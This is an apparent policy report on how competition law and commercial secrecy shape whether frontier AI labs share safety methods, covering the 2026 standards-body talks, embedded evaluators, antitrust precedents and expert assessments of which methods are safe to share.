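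In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, legal researcher Felstead (2026) suggests that the companies may have tested only public models because they feared attention from competition regulators. Commercial secrecy seems at least as likely an explanation, because a company preparing to launch GPT-5 had good reason not to show it to a competitor, whatever the law allowed. Either way, the tests couldn't catch problems before release, when they are easiest to fix and when a lab may already be using the model internally.

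### The talks of September 2026

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then discussed creating a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The talks began before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI expressed support the same day.

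Three days later, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal reports that he cited the airline industry as a precedent. In his reported remarks, he mentioned no method, test result or incident report that the three labs had exchanged, so the remarks are evidence of talks but not yet of shared safety knowledge.

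The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to the biggest companies writing them.

By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had tentatively named their organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs had wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The labs would go ahead without the government, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes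 Shape*.

The model for the new body is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on behalf of the industry. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. The labs have not said what powers their organisation would have. American nuclear operators also regulated themselves, but they had the backing of a government regulator and a shared insurance scheme.

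The plans cover testing by outsiders before a model's release, rules for reporting accidents, and a system for accrediting auditors. The organisation would also specify how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. Li (李) adds in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, that the planners disagreed about whether the organisation should run tests itself, since a US government centre already does some of this work. They also had to decide which companies to include. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected in the first round of evaluations.

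Of these functions, accident reporting would do the most to spread safety knowledge, provided that other labs can read the reports. A testing standard could require a lab to check whether its model deceives people without providing a method for making the model honest. It can still increase demand for such methods, because a lab that fails a test has a reason to look for a solution. If every lab must pass the same test before release, a rival that has a solution loses less by sharing it.

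The labs do not appear to have launched the organisation by early December, but they had signed ten broader principles of responsible development after a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the principles as commitments to a "human-centred approach" to AI. A company can sign such principles without telling its competitors how it makes its models safe.

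### Evaluators who work inside several labs

Safety lessons might also spread through people who work inside more than one lab. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded assessors, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, so METR has staff inside two of the closest competitors in AI.

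Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI can also redact its assessors' reports, and can ask for delays. Under both arrangements, an evaluator could probably warn publicly that a certain kind of training had made a model deceptive. Publishing the details of a solution would be harder, because a lab is much more likely to consider its training recipe confidential than the existence of a problem.

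Evaluators can also spread lessons without publishing them. Someone who has seen a monitoring system fail at one lab will know what to look for at another, and can ask a useful question without revealing why they thought of it. Accountants do something similar when they audit competing banks. But evaluators have to judge which knowledge is general experience and which is a client's secret. If METR uses separate teams to protect the two labs' secrets, it will lose some of this benefit.

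Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those regulators can require every bank to correct a fault found at one of them. METR has no such power over labs, so a lab can ignore its advice.

Competition law also applies when labs share information through an intermediary. Competitors can collude through a shared supplier, customer or adviser without meeting, which American lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. An evaluator would be unlikely to raise legal problems by telling each lab about a safety flaw, but it could by telling each lab when its rivals planned to release their next models, especially if the labs then delayed their own releases.

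### Which exchanges competition law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide customers. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. Sharing research can pass this test because it may lead to better products and avoid wasted effort.

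The table roughly shows how these principles apply to AI labs. The outcome of a real case would depend on the details of the agreement and the labs' combined market share.

| What competing labs do together | Probable treatment under American law |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about jailbreaks or accidents | Usually lawful |
| Test each other's released models | Usually lawful |
| Pool their research on safety methods | Usually lawful if each can still do its own research and release its own products |
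| Write a common safety standard | Usually lawful if the process is fair, but suspect if it shuts out smaller rivals |
| Tell each other about future prices or release dates | Risky, because it makes collusion easier |
| Agree not to be safer than each other | Probably unlawful |
| Agree to delay or limit new models | May be unlawful even if the motive is safety |

Shared research can turn into collusion, as the US government alleged in 1969 when it sued the main American carmakers over an arrangement to share patents on pollution controls. It accused them of using their cooperation to delay the equipment, since none would have to fear that a rival would offer it first. The companies settled without admitting guilt. The same danger appeared in the economic models of joint research, where firms that cooperate may agree to do less research.

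A European case distinguished more precisely between legal and illegal cooperation. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The companies had the technology to clean it better than the law required, but avoided competing to do so. The Commission accepted other parts of their cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid and joint work on dosing software. By analogy, AI labs could develop a monitoring tool together, but couldn't agree not to use a better one.

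In December 2024, the US government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies with less official guidance. The guidelines had included a "safety zone" for some joint research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could have tried to argue that Meta, SpaceXAI and a Chinese developer met this condition. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on possible new guidance, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). The FTC listed information and data sharing among the subjects that might need guidance.

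Europe has more detailed rules, including new guidelines on cooperation between competitors that the European Commission issued in 2023. They cover joint research, information exchange and technical standards. Some joint research is automatically exempt from the ban on restrictive agreements, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less, and the leading labs together probably exceed that. They could still defend an agreement by showing that it promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place.

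### Why an agreed slowdown is harder to defend

An agreement to slow down reduces what companies offer their customers, which is what cartels usually aim to do. Felstead considers a scheme in which labs tell each other when a model fails a safety test, and all pause until they can handle the danger. This could be one of the most useful safety measures, but a court could easily treat it as an illegal restriction on output. Felstead notes that even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it could have raised the same problem once the two companies worked out the details.

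A safety motive may not protect labs that agree to limit competition. In 1978, the US Supreme Court considered an American engineers' society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous, and said that such arguments should be made to Congress. Labs that defended a joint slowdown on the grounds that racing could kill everyone would be making a similar argument, though with far more at stake. European law may be more flexible, since under the Commission's guidelines benefits to society as a whole can sometimes count in an agreement's favour, as long as they also reach the customers harmed by the agreement.

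Within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. They say that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through public statements on 12 September, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

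The plaintiffs have to show that there was an agreement. American law generally lets a company watch its competitors and copy them, and four executives welcoming the same idea in public is weaker evidence than a private deal. It could therefore be lawful for each developer to slow down because it expects its rivals to do the same, provided they don't promise each other anything. But developers would probably find it harder to trust each other without promises, and detailed talks about who will slow down, and by how much, would give plaintiffs better evidence of an agreement.

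Encouragement from officials also gives the labs little protection under competition law. According to Li, the White House told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. But in 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies that had fixed prices with the knowledge of some officials. The labs would be much safer legally if Congress or a regulator with the proper authority ordered them all to slow down.

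### Whether labs need an exemption

Amodei's essay asked the government to mediate between the labs, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for a law or an exemption to begin. Lehane also said the three labs could coordinate on safety without a waiver. OpenAI has a good case if coordination means warnings, tests and shared research. The labs had already done all three without an exemption, and the plaintiffs sued over an alleged slowdown, not over an exchange of safety methods.

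Some lawyers agree that the labs already have considerable freedom. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the dispute over a waiver makes existing law look more restrictive than it is. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts who responded opposed a formal exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI, but many wanted guidance from regulators. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't name the experts or count their answers, so its report is closer to a collection of opinions than a survey.

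A company can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but a favourable letter only states the department's intentions. Customers and competitors can still sue, and those who win an antitrust case can usually collect three times their losses. A law can offer firmer protection. Congress has already limited these damages to the actual loss for some registered research ventures, and in 2015 it exempted companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyberattacks. Felstead suggests extending both laws to AI safety and making any permission to pause temporary and open to review.

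Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies exchange information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But according to Claims Journal, none of the AI proposals before Congress was likely to pass in 2026. As described, the exemption would protect exchanges of information that are probably lawful anyway, and would do little to protect an agreed slowdown.

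Anything broader faces strong opposition. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law so that they could collaborate. The head of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for regulation and exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October, the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, though they also propose a way to organise safety talks until the government takes the lead.

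Uncertainty about the law could still discourage labs from sharing lawful safety methods, because a cautious lawyer may forbid an exchange rather than risk having to defend it in court. The year of legal work behind the Forum's narrow agreement is some evidence of this. But competition law is also a convenient excuse for a lab that wants to keep a valuable method to itself. If Congress passed the Banks–Schiff exemption and the labs still exchanged little more than warnings, the risk of leaking capabilities would explain their secrecy better than the law would.

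## Expert judgement on which safety methods can be shared with rivals

If labs exchange little more than warnings for fear of leaking capabilities, it matters which safety methods would reveal the most about those capabilities. Hardly anyone has measured this, so most of the evidence is expert opinion.

### What experts said in 2023

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked experts whether they agreed with 50 statements about what the leading AI labs should do. They chose relevant sectors, then organisations, then people within those organisations, and added some experts from elsewhere. Of the 92 people they invited, 51 (55.4%) responded, about half of whom worked at AI labs.

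Schuett and colleagues hand-picked the sample and accept that it probably leaned towards people they knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one listed Anthropic, and none listed OpenAI or a Chinese institution.

Seven of the statements concerned publishing safety information or exchanging it with other labs.

| What labs should do | Agreed | Strongly agreed | People who answered |
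|---|---|---|---|
| Report accidents and near misses to governments and other labs | 96% | 76% | 51 |
| Share information about security threats and incidents with each other | 92% | 53% | 38 |
| Publish their strategy for making AI safe and aligned | 90% | 49% | 39 |
| Publish the results of outside scrutiny | 89% | 50% | 38 |
| Publish the results of their own risk assessments | 86% | 54% | 37 |
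| Let researchers from other labs examine powerful models before release | 59% | 18% | 39 |
| Notify other labs before releasing powerful models | 42% | 11% | 38 |

Respondents were much more supportive of warning other labs than of opening unreleased models to them. Few opposed notifying other labs (13%), but many were neutral or unsure. Labs have since done much the same, exchanging warnings through the Frontier Model Forum but limiting their tests of each other's models to released ones.

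Lab staff were more willing than academics or people in civil society to let rivals examine unreleased models. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average answer was 1.2, compared with 0.3 for academics and 0.2 for people in civil society. This is surprising, since sharing would expose their own employers' work, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant.

None of the 50 statements was about whether labs should share their safety methods. A lab can publish its alignment strategy without explaining how to carry it out. The statements about publishing the results of risk assessments and outside scrutiny made an exception for results that would unduly reveal proprietary information or create significant risk. A respondent could agree with both and still want a lab to withhold any method that might help a rival. When Schuett and colleagues asked what was missing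 from their list, one person suggested that labs should publish their safety research, and another that they should report the alignment techniques used in each model.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording increased agreement, and they didn't ask respondents for their reasons. They did hold a workshop with 21 of the people they had invited, to discuss what might stop labs from adopting good practices. Participants mentioned competition law and also liability, because a lab's records of a known danger could be used against it in court. This could discourage a lab from warning its rivals even when the warning would not help them build more capable models.

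There seems to be no newer survey of researchers or lab staff on these questions. The respondents answered almost two years before the Forum's members signed their agreement, and some may have changed their minds since.

### Which practices are risky to share between labs

An informal assessment from early 2024 rated individual practices. Its author thought labs could share most of them at little risk and recommended publishing those where possible. They included approaches to risk assessment, outside audits, background checks and red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

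The exceptions were cybersecurity, alignment techniques and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), for which the author preferred exchange within a smaller group. Similarly, cybersecurity firms already publish general advice but share detailed instructions more selectively.

The table of ratings doesn't quite match this summary. It lists a low downside for cybersecurity and a high one for incident reporting, because an incident report might alert other labs to a useful new ability. The ratings are one person's subjective judgements, and the inconsistency shows how easily these can shift.

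The same assessment rated alignment techniques high on both the safety they could add and the harm that sharing them could do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) emphasises the benefits, arguing that exchanging alignment methods would speed up their adoption, avoid duplicated work and raise the minimum level of safety across the industry.

Both views can be right, because a method with a large leak may still be worth sharing if it prevents enough accidents. Suppose sharing a protocol leaks nothing but cuts a rival's accident risk only from 10% to 9.5%, while sharing a training method cuts it from 10% to 6% but lowers the discoverer's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. If the other numbers are the same as in the earlier even-race example, sharing the training method is worth four times as much to the discoverer. The two are worth the same if sharing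 the training method lowers that chance by almost 9 points. A lab therefore cannot decide what to share first from a low-risk rating alone.

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Lara Thurnherr sorts the information that government AI safety institutes hold according to the risk that it belongs to a company and the risk that a leak would advance AI capabilities or threaten national security.

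Thurnherr would share standards for tests and risk management by default, along with testing software and definitions of an AI incident. She would decide case by case whether to share early research results and complete testing methods. By default, she would withhold test results for unreleased models, companies' technical secrets and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, which could help someone steal a model.

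This last judgement doesn't have to conflict with the survey, where almost everyone wanted labs to report accidents, because a lab can tell others that an attack happened and what kind of weakness it exploited without describing its own defences. Thurnherr was considering a network of institutes from different countries, so a lab sharing with a direct competitor might want to be stricter.

### Sharing with a rival state

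Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of cooperating on AI safety with a geopolitical rival. Cooperation could advance AI in general, help the rival catch up, or expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's infrastructure. It could also give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in software the two sides build together.

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of work against these risks and conclude that verification methods and shared protocols are the easiest to cooperate on. Verification methods let one side check another's claims, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. These methods reveal little that would help a rival build better AI, because the two sides can agree in advance on what to check. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed surveillance flights over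 their territory but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

Verification still carries some security risk. An inspector might learn how a data centre protects itself, and a rival that helped design the checks might build in a secret way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. They also warn that methods for proving how an AI system will behave are far from adequate for language models or complex agents. Rivals who cooperate on verification could therefore check that the others are keeping to an agreement long before they could prove that their systems are safe.

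Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules for protecting a model's weights. They score best because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use standards to favour their own industries.

If both sides already know everything in a protocol, sharing it can make a rival safer only by persuading it to do something it had neglected. That may still be valuable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) states that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. But such a protocol can't replace a method that nobody else has discovered.

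Evaluations are riskier to share because testers try to find the most that a model can do. Telling a model to "think step by step", for instance, helps testers measure its abilities but also improves its performance on many tasks. Tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks can also involve specialist knowledge that governments want to protect. Bucknall and colleagues consider tests for false or biased content much easier to share.

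The fourth area, shared infrastructure, ranges from testing software to a jointly owned computing cluster. A cluster could help a rival train dangerous systems, while high-level testing software probably reveals nothing sensitive, so a single rating for the whole area is of limited use.

Bucknall and colleagues didn't try to estimate the benefits of cooperation or identify the best areas for it. None of the 22 authors listed a Chinese affiliation, so their ratings are mostly a Western view of what a rival might exploit. A Chinese lab might worry more about back doors in American software than about leaking its own methods.

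### What Chinese and American researchers already share

From 2017 to 2022, American AI safety researchers wrote more papers with co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, according to data from Bucknall and colleagues. Most American safety research has no foreign co-author, however. People who write a paper together usually intend to publish it, so these figures are better evidence of scientific openness than of a willingness to share secrets.

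By early 2025, the two governments had cooperated much less. They had held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

A March 2025 report by Blomquist and colleagues has co-authors from Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. They list safety work that developers can clearly separate from capability research, such as monitoring tools, testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and accident response plans. Alignment research and scalable oversight are much harder to separate. For sensitive methods, they suggest using trusted intermediaries or sharing the main principles without the technical details.

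The report, whose co-authors did not necessarily agree on every point, also describes two other statements involving Chinese experts. Both favoured cooperation, but for different purposes. A Chinese report released in Shanghai in July 2024 treated shared knowledge and the ability to govern AI as public goods, and covered fairness and reliability as well as safety. Scientists from China and the West who met in Venice that September focused on preventing catastrophes and proposed international funds for independent research on safety and verification.

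The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a May 2026 meeting, is the newest sign of agreement. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from Alibaba, Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance, as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Four of its 14 steering committee members work at institutions in China, and another represents the Frontier Model Forum.

Bengio and colleagues argue that countries and companies often have a mutual interest in research on managing AI's risks, and that sharing much of it has "little to no competitive cost". Their strongest example is the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download. If developers in one country release a dangerous model, people everywhere can use it and nobody can recall it, so every country has a reason to want foreign developers to have good safeguards. Bengio and colleagues consider careful filtering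 of training data the hardest safeguard to remove from such a model, and they call for shared filters that exclude material useful for making weapons.

The claim about cost has an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which could cover most of the training methods that labs keep secret. The Consensus is also an agreed statement, not a poll, so it doesn't show how many contributors had doubts. Their employers did not promise to share anything by letting them take part.

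### How kinds of safety method compare

| Kind of safety method | Capability leak | Security risk | Need for tacit know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Moderate |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | High if they use special hardware |
| Evaluation methods | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Low for software |
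| Reports of accidents and failures | Low | Low without security details | Low |
| Filters for training data | Low | Moderate for weapons material | Low |
| Alignment training | Moderate to high | Low | Moderate to high |
| Interpretability tools | Disputed | Low | Moderate to high |

The leak and security ratings in the first four rows condense those of Bucknall and colleagues, using the higher rating where two of their risks fall under one heading. Bucknall and colleagues argued for their ratings rather than measuring them. The ratings in the other rows are rougher judgements based on the other assessments and on what labs have published. For example, a filter for weapons material gets a moderate security rating because its design could reveal which information is most dangerous.

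None of these experts rated the need for tacit know-how, so that column is an inference, guided partly by Ding's argument that simple methods are easier to pass on than complex ones. Protocols get a moderate rating because Blomquist and colleagues describe a shortage of specialised staff.

Experts disagree most about methods that improve a model's behaviour or explain how it works. Blomquist and colleagues list interpretability tools as safety work that developers could credibly separate from capability research, but also warn that better interpretability could lead to more sophisticated and riskier AI. Whether a tool only detects deception or also helps engineers improve the model probably matters more than its label. Evaluations raise a similar problem, since sharing a test result reveals much less than sharing the technique that produced it. The measured overlap between safety and capability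 scores doesn't settle whether interpretability tools or evaluation techniques are safe to share.

The agreement between these experts is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of them worked together. Bucknall's co-authors include Thurnherr and three of the people who wrote the report with Blomquist. One of those three, Robert Trager, also answered the 2023 survey. Bucknall, Bengio and at least two of their co-authors contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which cites their paper to support its claim about mutual interest.
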